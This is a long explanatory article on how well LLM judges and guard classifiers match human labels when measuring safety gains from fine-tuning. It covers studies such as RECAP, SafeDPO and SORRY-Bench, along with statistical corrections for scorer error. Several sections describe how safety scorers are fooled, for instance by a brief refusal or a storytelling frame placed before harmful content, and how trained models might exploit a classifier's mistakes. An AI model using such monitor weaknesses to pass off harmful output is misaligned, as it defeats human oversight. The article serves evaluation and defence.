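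GPT-4's scores showed the same tendency as those labellers' ratings. When asked for the best scams for taking people's money, a model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels described eight in some detail. GPT-4 scored this answer 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, depending on the instructions. SafeDPO's model suggested starting a business, freelancing or selling things online, and scored between 8 and 10. These scores are reasonable if helpfulness means serving the user's real interests, but the wrong way round if it means doing what the user asked.

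This explanation fits GPT-4's scores better than the reward model's. The model that described the scams was the most harmful in the study, with only 37.6% of its responses harmless according to the cost model. If the reward model treated harmful answers as unhelpful, it should have given this model a low score. Instead, it gave this model its highest score, 4.27, while GPT-4 gave it 4.32 out of 10, about the same as the SFT model. The reward model evidently didn't penalize harmful answers as such. The format of the question may also matter. A person might answer "yes" for a clumsy response that addresses the request, while a model trained to distinguish good answers from better ones might give the same response a low score.

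Human raters in the two studies also disagreed. Dai and colleagues' evaluators found the safety-trained model much more helpful than the original, while Kim and colleagues' annotators, in the later study, found theirs much less helpful. The starting models weren't identical, but the instructions are the more likely cause, because Kim and colleagues told their annotators in advance that a kind redirection doesn't count as help. A finding about how helpful people found a model is therefore incomplete without the definition of helpfulness they were given.

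Kim and colleagues tried to separate helpfulness from safety by looking only at pairs in which both responses were safe. In these pairs, GPT-5.1 judged SafeDPO's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's 59.7% of the time. The annotators had scored the two methods within 0.2 points of each other on helpfulness, but a yes-or-no label may be too coarse to show such a difference. Neither figure is strong evidence of usefulness to honest users, which has to be tested with harmless requests like those in XSTest.

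### RECAP: three people and three automated judges

Automated scorers and people agreed most closely in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, the paper's method, RECAP, sometimes inserts a bad start to that reasoning, either harmful reasoning after a dangerous request or needlessly cautious reasoning after a harmless one. The model earns a high reward only if it recovers and gives a good final answer. The comparison model was trained on the same data with ordinary reinforcement learning, using an algorithm called DAPO.

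To check their results, the team had three people and three automated judges score a shared set of 250 responses to harmful requests. Some came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, and others from WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the harm. These are the shares of safe responses, averaged over three runs:

| Scorer | DAPO | RECAP | Difference (points) | Kappa with the human majority |
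|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.0% | 92.8% | 10.8 | |
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 93.6% | 11.2 | 0.83 |
| Granite Guardian | 81.6% | 92.8% | 11.2 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.8% | 92.0% | 11.2 | 0.76 |

Human raters and automated judges agreed on the direction and size of the difference between the models, and on their ranking. Assuming each model supplied 250 responses, the difference was 27 responses for people and 28 for every automated judge. Granite Guardian, an IBM guard classifier, didn't overstate the improvement, although one would expect it to because the team had used it as the safety reward in training.

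But this comparison could miss inflated scores, because both models had trained against Granite Guardian. If both had learned to exploit its mistakes to a similar degree, its scores would be too high for both, and the error would cancel out of the difference. Granite Guardian rated neither model safer than people did, which is reassuring. A better test would include the model from before reinforcement learning, which had never trained against the classifier. Peng and colleagues also measured the larger gain from that starting point. On StrongREJECT, the 8-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses rose from 57.8% to 99.7% with RECAP, but only GPT-4o judged those responses.

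Granite Guardian and people disagreed about some individual responses, even though their totals nearly matched. Across both models, people considered 12.6% of responses harmful and Granite Guardian 12.8%. If the kappa of 0.80 also covers both models together, the two gave different labels to about 4.4% of responses. Because the totals are nearly equal, Granite Guardian must have passed about one in six of the responses that people considered harmful and flagged a similar number that people considered safe. These errors might not balance on prompts where harm is rarer, because there would be fewer harmful responses to miss and more harmless ones to flag.

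The StrongREJECT responses in the sample can't have been very hard to judge. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o rated 96.8% of the 8-billion-parameter DAPO model's responses safe and 99.7% of RECAP's. If most of them are plain refusals, nearly any judge will rate them correctly. Judges are more likely to disagree on WildJailbreak, where GPT-4o rated 72.9% of DAPO's responses safe and 88.8% of RECAP's.

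### OpenAI's test with reviewers who never saw the policy

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in how OpenAI trains its models for safety. Earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. "Safe-completion" training instead rewards the model for responses that are as helpful as possible without breaking the safety policy. Such a response might give a general explanation without dangerous details, or refuse and offer alternatives.

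The team compared two pairs of models. The first pair, used in a controlled experiment, differed only in which of the two kinds of safety training each model had received. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were released products that also differed in many other ways. OpenAI's automated grader, a reasoning model that applied the company's policy, scored four responses from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users.

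For the human evaluation, the team drew 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from the same pool. Three to five outside reviewers saw each pair of responses in random order, without the models' names. They rated the safety of each response from 0 to 3, where 2 and 3 counted as safe, and chose the more helpful one. They did not see OpenAI's policy, so they used their own idea of harm.

| | Rated safe, refusal training | Rated safe, safe-completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion |
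|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness verdicts were ties.

For the released models, both the automated grader and the reviewers rated GPT-5 Thinking safer. The grader measured gains of 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, and 10 points on openly malicious ones. The reviewers measured a gain about half as large, 5 points overall, but their figure also includes harmless requests, where there was less harm to remove, and covers only one subject area. If half of the reviewers' prompts were harmless and showed no change, the two results would nearly match.

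In the controlled experiment, the automated and human scores may have differed even in direction. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the automated scores showed slightly more unsafe responses after safe-completion training. The reviewers, who rated responses to harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests on the same subject, found the new model three points safer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra failures were mild, and a response that reveals slightly more than the policy allows could well seem acceptable to someone who has never read the policy. But they report the human results for all three kinds of request together, so it is unclear whether the reviewers also saw a small decline on the malicious ones.

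The reviewers' ratings support the claim that the remaining failures were less serious. The share of responses with the lowest rating, 0, fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The average rating rose much less, from 2.51 to 2.57 in the experiment and from 2.46 to 2.59 between the two models, because most responses were already safe.

People and the automated grader also agreed about helpfulness here, unlike in the SafeDPO study, probably because the two studies used different baseline models. Kim and colleagues' SFT model answered many harmful requests, so safety training removed answers that their annotators had to count as helpful. OpenAI's older models already refused such requests, and a refusal with useful alternatives is easily more helpful than a bare "I can't help with that". Such responses also score higher on the grader's scale,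 where a bare refusal gets 1 point out of 4 and appropriate alternatives get 3, although Kim and colleagues' annotators would have had to label many of those alternatives unhelpful.

This study gives the best evidence of the four that a gain measured by automated scoring can persist when harm is defined differently. OpenAI's policy shaped the new model's training and the automated grading, but not the reviewers' judgements. However, the reviewers saw both responses side by side. A dangerous answer may look worse next to a careful one, which could make the difference in their ratings larger than if they had seen each response alone. Neither comparison between models measures the full gain from safety training, because the older model in each pair had also been safety-trained.

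### Could these studies have found a disagreement?

Four studies are a small basis for a general rule, though others exist. These four also call for caution because in each, the developers of the new method ran the evaluation, and their method won. A team whose human raters contradicted its automated scores might have revised the method or left out the comparison.

Even a poor automated scorer can agree with people that harm fell if the fall is large. A scorer that caught only 60% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless ones would have measured a fall in harmful responses from 41% to 21% for the models in the Safe RLHF study. The size of that fall is badly wrong, but the scorer would still pass a test that checked only the direction. Smaller gaps between models are more informative, and scorers and people agree less about them. SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF shrank from eight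 points to one when people did the scoring.

Shared definitions make agreement even more likely. In the first two studies, GPT-4's instructions for judging harmlessness listed the same 14 categories of harm that the crowdworkers used to label the Safe RLHF training data. GPT-4 and crowdworkers who followed that list would both miss any harm it left out.

In the early experiment on summaries, people's and automated scorers' judgments diverged once the model was clearly overoptimized. None of the four studies used both to track a model through training to that point. Dai and colleagues deliberately stopped before it, so a developer who trains harder or checks less often can't assume the same agreement between people and automated scorers that they found.

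A study designed to find disagreement would have people and an automated scorer label the same responses from the model before and after training, then report how often their labels differed for each model. Peng and colleagues came closest, but they left out the model from before training. In the SafeDPO study, people labeled responses from both before and after training, but on fewer prompts than the automated scorers used.

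## Checking an automated scorer against human labels

In the RECAP study, Granite Guardian's harm rate was close to the human raters' because its misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out. A successful safety fine-tune can upset that balance. To find out what kinds of errors a scorer makes, people have to label responses it has scored and compare the two labels for each response.

Comparing the scorer with human labels gives its sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless responses it passes. A single agreement figure combines the two and mostly reflects the scorer's accuracy on whichever kind of response is more common. If 3% of a model's responses are harmful, a scorer that passes everything agrees with the human labels 97% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

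### Drawing and labelling the sample

A simple random sample works badly for a model that is already fairly safe. With a harm rate of 3%, 200 random responses contain about six harmful ones, too few to estimate sensitivity. It is more efficient to sample separately from the responses the scorer flagged and those it passed. In this invented example, a fine-tuned model has written 10,000 responses:

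| Scorer's verdict | Responses | Labelled by people | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 160 | 320 |
| Passed | 9,600 | 480 | 6 | 120 |

People labelled half of the flagged responses but only one in twenty of the passed ones, so each labelled harmful response represents two if the scorer flagged it and twenty if the scorer passed it. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 320 out of 440, or 73%. Pooling the labels without weighting them would give 160 out of 166, or 96%, which is a large overestimate. The 73% also depends heavily on the six labelled harmful responses that the scorer missed, so extra labelling is most useful for responses that the scorer passed.

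The evaluator should check the scorer against human labels separately for the model before and after fine-tuning, and for each prompt set and broad category of harm. If there isn't enough money for every combination, checking the two models separately matters most, because measuring a safety gain means comparing them directly.

The labellers should work blind to the model and the scorer's verdict, and they shouldn't revisit only the cases where they and the scorer disagree. For *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that include images, researchers checked Claude Opus 5.5's safety verdicts on 300 randomly chosen conversations and found that 269 matched their own. They also inspected each disagreement. Any label that a person changes during such an inspection raises the agreement rate, while cases in which the person and the scorer were both wrong are never rechecked. A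 fairer review would also include some of the agreements, without showing which cases they are.

Readers should also check the denominator of a published error rate. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses and an automated judge matched them on 234. The paper gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and concludes that the judge misses one violation in ten. But that rate is 26 missed violations divided by all 270 responses, including the harmless ones. The judge also had 10 false alarms and a reported precision of 94.4% (the share of its flags that were correct), so it must have flagged about 169 harmful responses correctly. With the 26 it missed, that makes about 195 harmful responses, so it missed about 13% of them. The false positive rate has the same problem, since the 10 false alarms are 3.7% of all responses but about 13% of the harmless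 ones.

### SORRY-Bench's 7,040 labels

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built a good example of such a dataset in *SORRY-Bench*. It has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from terrorism to legal advice. The team collected eight responses to each request from different language models, and eight more to reworded versions, such as translations or slang. Between them, six of the researchers labelled all 7,040 responses, which took about 50 hours. As a check, all six also labelled the same 100 responses, and the average kappa between pairs of them was 0.905.

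A response counted as fulfilment if it contained substantial content that directly helped with the request, even if it also contained apologies or disclaimers. Everything else, including nonsense, counted as refusal. The labels therefore record compliance rather than harm, so a sensible answer to a legal question counts as fulfilment. Fulfilments made up 30.4% of responses. Each category had an average of about 49 fulfilments and 111 refusals, enough for a rough estimate of both kinds of error.

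The team kept 4,400 of the labels for testing scorers and used the others to train some of them. In these results, sensitivity is the share of fulfilments that a scorer recognized and specificity the share of refusals:

| Scorer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on the training labels | 93.4% | 91.1% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 96.5% | 0.79 |
| WildGuard | 97.7% | 73.8% | 0.61 |
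| HarmBench classifier | 48.5% | 97.2% | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.7% | 85.7% | 0.41 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 65.9% | 74.5% | 0.37 |

Kappa alone does not show whether a scorer overcounts or undercounts fulfilled requests. WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier have fairly similar kappas, but if a model fulfilled exactly half of the requests, WildGuard would label about 62% as fulfilled and the HarmBench classifier about 26%.

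The fine-tuned Mistral judge was trained on labelled responses to every request in the test, so it would probably do worse on requests it had never seen. Xie and colleagues also describe some of its mistakes. When asked for a website that presents eating disorders as healthy, one model produced a detailed numbered plan for a site about healthy eating, which the judge classified as fulfilment. Another model wrote a tweet calling climate change a hoax, then added a note that the tweet was fictional and a responsible use of social media, and the judge classified this response as a refusal. In both cases, its classification seems to have depended more on the response's form than on its content.

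### When only the wording changes

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges for this kind of mistake. Each judge saw two copies of the same response, one with an apology added at the start, and was asked which was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97% for the apologetic copy, where 100% means always choosing it. Command R had a net preference of 49% against the apologetic copy, and Command R Plus was almost indifferent.

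The effect was much smaller under realistic conditions. When the researchers compared two models and added an apology to all of one model's responses, that model's win rate rose by about 6 percentage points on average and by 15 points with the most susceptible judge. Swapping the order of the two responses shifted the win rate by up to 29 points.

The judges that agreed best with human annotators were not consistently the ones least influenced by apologies. Safe responses often begin with an apology, so a judge that only looked for apologies would agree with people quite well on ordinary data. A validation sample can expose this shortcut only if it contains harmful responses with apologies and harmless responses without them.

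Guard classifiers have similar weaknesses. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. People labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. A storytelling style had the largest effect on the classifiers:

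| Guard classifier | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, storytelling | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The 24-point rise in the HarmBench classifier's miss rate is only 12 responses out of 50, so its exact size is uncertain. News style also raised the classifier's miss rate, by 12 points, but bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers.

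A rewrite can still alter the content slightly. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this by leaving 600 JailbreakBench responses unchanged and adding fixed text before or after them. They tested nine such additions on eight scorers. They also scored the original responses repeatedly, because a scorer that gives identical text different scores will appear to react to style even when it doesn't.

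Most of the scorers changed few of their verdicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed at most 1.2% of its correct verdicts, less than its ordinary inconsistency of 1.5%. But when a harmful response began with a brief refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.4%. Llama Guard 4 was most sensitive to a preface about a university course, which changed 12.3% of its verdicts. Repeating the scoring and taking a majority vote hardly helped, so the errors were mostly systematic.

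Much of GPT-4o-mini's problem came from its instructions, even though they already warned that a refusal followed by harmful details is unsafe. When Zhou and colleagues replaced them with shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only harmful content, the share of changed verdicts fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. Additions that changed only the tone, without a claim such as "I can't help", had small effects on every LLM judge and guard classifier. Two annotators checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as scorer errors, but one annotator was an author and the other labelled only part of the sample.

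A scorer's sensitivity to style is a particular problem when measuring safety gains, because safety tuning changes how a model writes. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) describes current safety training as acting mainly on the first few words of a response and teaching stock refusals such as "Sorry, I can't help with that". In its experiments, Llama-2-7B fulfilled 78.18% of SORRY-Bench's requests before fine-tuning, and a version trained with DPO fulfilled 6.59%. A scorer comparing two such models scores far more apologies from the second.

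Suppose, as an extreme case, that fine-tuning taught a model to begin every response with a brief refusal and changed nothing else. If 30% of its responses were harmful before and after, GPT-4o-mini with the longer instructions would flag about 29% of the old responses but only about 23% of the new ones, assuming no false alarms. The developer could then report a safety gain of nearly six percentage points even though the model was no safer.

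Some changes in style can instead make responses look more harmful. When Zhou and colleagues put an invented passage of safety reasoning before harmful responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten that it had previously missed. Hu and colleagues also train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, a model might look slightly more harmful after learning to do this.

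### Some kinds of harm are harder to score

The apologetic opening changed 46% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on disinformation and 44% of those on sexual content, but none of its 17 correct verdicts on malware and hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such an opening blends into prose more easily than into code.

Judges also disagree about some subjects without any added text. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, studied this for Canada's National Research Council and IMDA, a Singaporean government agency. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 requests about violence, crime and self-harm. Six LLM judges then answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal. These are the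 results in English, with Krippendorff's alpha as the measure of agreement beyond chance:

| Question | Regulated fields: raw agreement | Regulated fields: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |

On regulated advice, the judges agreed about safety no more than chance, partly because Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the responses, gave every one of them the same safety verdict in all six languages tested. The judges seem to have defined "safe" differently in fields like finance, and reading the responses more carefully wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

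Nearly perfect raw agreement can also be almost uninformative. For Telugu translations of the responses about regulated fields, the judges agreed 99.2% of the time on which were refusals, with an alpha of 0.05. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared each of two judges, Command-A and Gemma, with itself across the six languages, each had a raw agreement of 99.9% and an alpha of 0.00. A single "yes" among 1,800 verdicts is enough to produce both figures. There were almost no refusals, so the test could not show whether the judges would have recognized them.

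The study shows that a reported safety gain on financial advice could depend heavily on the choice of judge. It had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

Guard classifiers can differ by subject even when their overall figures look alike. For Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, three of them scored the same responses from models that could draw on retrieved documents. These are the shares they flagged as unsafe:

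| Category | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma applied four policies, which covered dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Fraud doesn't fit neatly under any of them, so if a developer trained a model to stop helping with scams, ShieldGemma would probably measure almost no gain, even though its overall flag rate lies between those of the other two scorers.

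### The audit that found judges close to guessing

The least favorable results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, either unchanged or altered by methods meant to get around safety training. These methods tend to produce odd text, which helps test a scorer on unfamiliar material. People rated the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

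Four scorers then judged a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the scorers' accuracies were close to 50%. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful didn't help. JailJudge, another scorer, gave a random harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B a higher score than a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on how the researchers had altered the requests.

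These figures measure the scorers' accuracy on a selected set of responses, not on everything a model writes. To save money, the researchers had people label only responses that a StrongREJECT scorer had already flagged as harmful. The dataset therefore contained almost no plain refusals, and every harmless response in it was one that scorer had got wrong. This selection may explain more of the poor results than the odd text does, since the unaltered requests were among the hardest cases for Llama-3.1-8B.

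If 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals that any scorer marks as safe, and the other 100 are of the kind in the audit, a scorer that gets 55 of those 100 right is 55% accurate on them but 95.5% accurate overall. A true harm rate of 2% or 3% would mean only 20 or 30 harmful responses, so the 45 errors could easily distort the measured rate. The audit is therefore relevant to models that are already fairly safe.

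The paper also appears to have swapped two percentages. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the dataset and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right, because the paper states that there were fewer responses at each higher rating, so the three harmful ratings can't account for more than 60% of the total. People therefore considered only about one in five of the flagged responses harmful, which is far from the "relatively balanced" dataset the paper describes.

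False alarms on that scale are a serious problem for evaluations that sample many responses to each prompt and count the prompt as a failure if the scorer flags any of them. One method in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request, enough to make a false alarm likely even if the scorer rarely raises one. Someone has to check the flagged responses before they count as failures.

Adding more scorers didn't solve the problem. On some requests the four scorers agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Each scorer was also tested on the responses that the other three had all misjudged. For three of the four, accuracy fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on these responses. If the scorers' errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed the same.

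### Why other studies find high agreement

Several recent studies report much better agreement. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 responses without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. Kappa between the two was 0.86 for unsafe compliance and 0.91 for refusal. For unsafe compliance, it was 0.92 in English but 0.82 in Chinese. This is a careful check, although it relied on one annotator.

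The sample deliberately included extra unsafe responses, which tends to raise kappa because kappa falls when one label is rare. Elsewhere in the study, two LLM judges agreed on 95.2% of verdicts about unsafe compliance, but their kappa was only 0.67, which implies that they called only about 8% of the responses unsafe. The contrast with *A Coin Flip for Safety* probably arises because the 185 responses included ordinary refusals, which are easy to classify, while the audit had filtered most of them out. Balance can't explain the contrast, because that paper's test set was also balanced.

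In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), researchers labelled 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automated judges had disagreed. They left 108 out of the agreement figures because people had found them ambiguous. On the remaining 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (77%). Choosing disputed cases lowers agreement, and dropping ambiguous ones probably raises it, so neither percentage would apply to an ordinary test set.

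A high overall agreement rate may also be a poor guide to accuracy on the cases that matter most. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a guard classifier agreed with the human majority on the safety of 95 out of 100 final answers. But the paper is mainly about models whose reasoning and final answer differ in safety. The automated system labelled only five responses as safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer, and people agreed with four of those labels. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The responses were also selected by their automated label, so these checks don't measure how many such responses the system missed.

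A scorer's agreement with human labels also depends on what it has to judge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked an LLM judge whether a response matched a reference answer. The judge agreed with people 95% to 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92. When an LLM judge had to decide whether a response was a refusal and for what reason, kappa was only 0.71 to 0.73. Comparing a response with a known answer is easier than deciding why a model declined, and deciding whether financial advice is safe may be harder still.

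A scorer's agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside people's agreement with one another. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-5.2 and a human annotator reached a kappa of 0.61 on whether a response fully complied with a harmful request, while two people reached 0.56. On a broader definition of compliance, the kappa was 0.57 for the judge and a person and 0.69 for two people. The samples were different and fairly small (140 and 50 responses), so the gaps may be due to chance. Still, people did no better than the judge on full compliance, so the kappa of 0.61 does not by itself show that the judge is poor. A clearer definition of full compliance would probably improve that figure more than a stronger judge would.

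## Correcting a measured gain for scorer errors and sampling noise

The share of a model's responses that a scorer flags depends on the true harm rate and the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, so a developer who knows the flagged share, sensitivity and specificity can estimate the harm rate. The corrected gain is the estimated harm rate before fine-tuning minus the estimate after. But the sensitivity and specificity usually come from small samples of human labels, and errors in them can leave the corrected gain further from the truth than the raw one.

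### From the flagged share to the harm rate

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's responses is harmful. A scorer with sensitivity $s$ flags a share $s$ of those. It also wrongly flags a share $1-c$ of the harmless responses, where $c$ is its specificity. In total it flags

$$q = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The correction requires $s + c$ to be greater than 1, which is true of any scorer that does better than flagging at random.

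If the scorer has the same $s$ and $c$ for both models, subtracting the two flagged shares gives

$$q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}} = (s + c - 1)(p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}})$$

The factor $s + c - 1$ is less than 1 unless the scorer is perfect, so the measured gain is too small.

Crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF study found harm rates of 53.1% before training and 2.5% after. A hypothetical scorer with sensitivity and specificity $s = c = 0.858$ would flag about 52% of responses before training and 16% after, for a gain of 36 points instead of 51. The value 0.858 is the overall accuracy of the study's unified cost model, whose actual sensitivity and specificity may differ from each other.

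Nearly all of the error comes from scoring the safer model. Before training, missed harmful responses lower the measured rate of harmful responses by 7.5 points and false alarms raise it by 6.7, so the two errors almost cancel. After training, misses lower the rate by only 0.4 points while false alarms raise it by 13.8, and about 87% of the responses the scorer flags are harmless.

The measured percentage reduction is also too low, at 69% instead of 95%. A scorer with no false alarms would give the correct percentage even if it missed half the harm, because $q$ would equal $s\,p$ and the $s$ would cancel. Specificity therefore matters most when reporting a percentage reduction.

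### When the scorer's sensitivity changes

Now suppose, again hypothetically, that fine-tuning changes how the model writes, and the scorer catches 95% of harmful responses before but only 70% after. Its specificity is 98% for both models. The true harm rate falls from 40% to 30%, but the scorer flags 39.2% and then 22.4%, for a gain of 16.8 points. This time the measured gain is too large. With a constant specificity, it has two parts:

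$$q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}} = (s_{\text{after}} + c - 1)(p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}) + (s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}})\,p_{\text{before}}$$

The first part, 6.8 points, is the real improvement, shrunk as before. The other 10 points come from the drop in sensitivity.

Applying the correction formula with the old model's error rates makes the estimated gain less accurate. It gives harm rates of 40% and 21.9%, a gain of 18.1 points. The scorer therefore needs a separate human check for each model.

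In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found signs that a judge's error rate varies with the model being judged. GPT-4o-mini predicted which of two responses a person preferred, one of which always came from Claude Opus 4. When people preferred the other response, GPT-4o-mini agreed 74% of the time if Gemini 2.5 Flash had written it, but only 44% if Qwen3-235B had. Each percentage is based on roughly 25 comparisons, so chance may explain part of the difference.

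### A judge check with two readings

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that introduces harder training pairs gradually. GPT-4o-mini judged all the responses and flagged 23.5% from ordinary DPO and 9.9% from the new method, a difference of 13.6 points.

To check the judge, the team drew 100 responses that it had flagged and 100 that it had passed, spread across models, benchmarks and training methods. Two of the authors labelled all 200 without seeing the judge's verdict or which model had written the response, and then settled their disagreements. The judge matched their labels 93% of the time:

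| Judge's verdict | People: harmful | People: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 1 |
| Passed | 13 | 87 |

In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had marked a harmful response as safe. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the judge underreports harm, and that this makes their measured improvement smaller because ordinary DPO produces more harmful responses for the judge to miss.

That is correct if the judge misses the same share of both models' harmful responses. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 88% (99 out of 112) and a specificity of 99%. Applying these values to both models gives corrected harm rates of 25.6% and 10.0%, which increases the improvement to 15.6 points. The 88% is probably too high, though, because half of the sampled responses were flagged ones.

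Another assumption that fits the table equally well is that 13% of the responses the judge passes are harmful, whichever model wrote them. The judge passes more of the new method's responses, so it also misses more harmful ones. The harm rates are then 33.2% and 21.5%, and the improvement shrinks to 11.7 points.

The published counts don't show how many of the 13 missed responses came from each training method, so they can't be used to tell which assumption is closer to the truth. One reason to suspect that sensitivity changed is that GPT-4o-mini selected the training data, keeping only pairs in which it considered the preferred response safe and the other unsafe. Models trained on those pairs may have learned some of the harm it overlooks, and a method that learns the pairs more thoroughly could have learned more of it. The new method very probably did reduce harm, but the check doesn't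 show that the measured improvement is conservative.

### How uncertain a corrected rate is

Human labels provide only estimates of $s$ and $c$, and those estimates add uncertainty of their own. Let $n$ be the number of responses with only an automated score, $m_1$ the number that people labelled harmful and $m_0$ the number that they labelled harmless. The standard error of the corrected harm rate is then approximately

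$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0}}$$

The three terms under the root account for uncertainty in the flagged share, the sensitivity and the specificity. A 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study, extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues recommend a version adjusted for small samples.

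In the first hypothetical case, suppose the developer scores 10,000 responses from the fine-tuned model and people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. The corrected harm rate is 2.5%, plus or minus 9.4 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, so scoring another million responses would barely narrow the margin. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, people would label about five harmless responses for every harmful one, which would narrow the margin to roughly 7 points. But if people labelled 200 random responses and the developer ignored the scorer, the margin would be about 2.2 points.

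Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited automated scores. If a scorer's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to help at any harm rate at all. When both are 85.8%, it helps only if the true harm rate is between about 39% and 61%. At a harm rate of 2.5%, both would need to be about 97.7%. This formula is therefore least useful for safe models, the ones developers most want to measure.

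Their own tests were about general quality. In simulations with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected share almost always missed it. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses, none of seven LLM judges was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

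### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the harm rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the responses being evaluated, and the developer measures how far the share flagged by the scorer in that sample is above or below the share people label harmful. PPI subtracts this difference from the flagged share of the full set.

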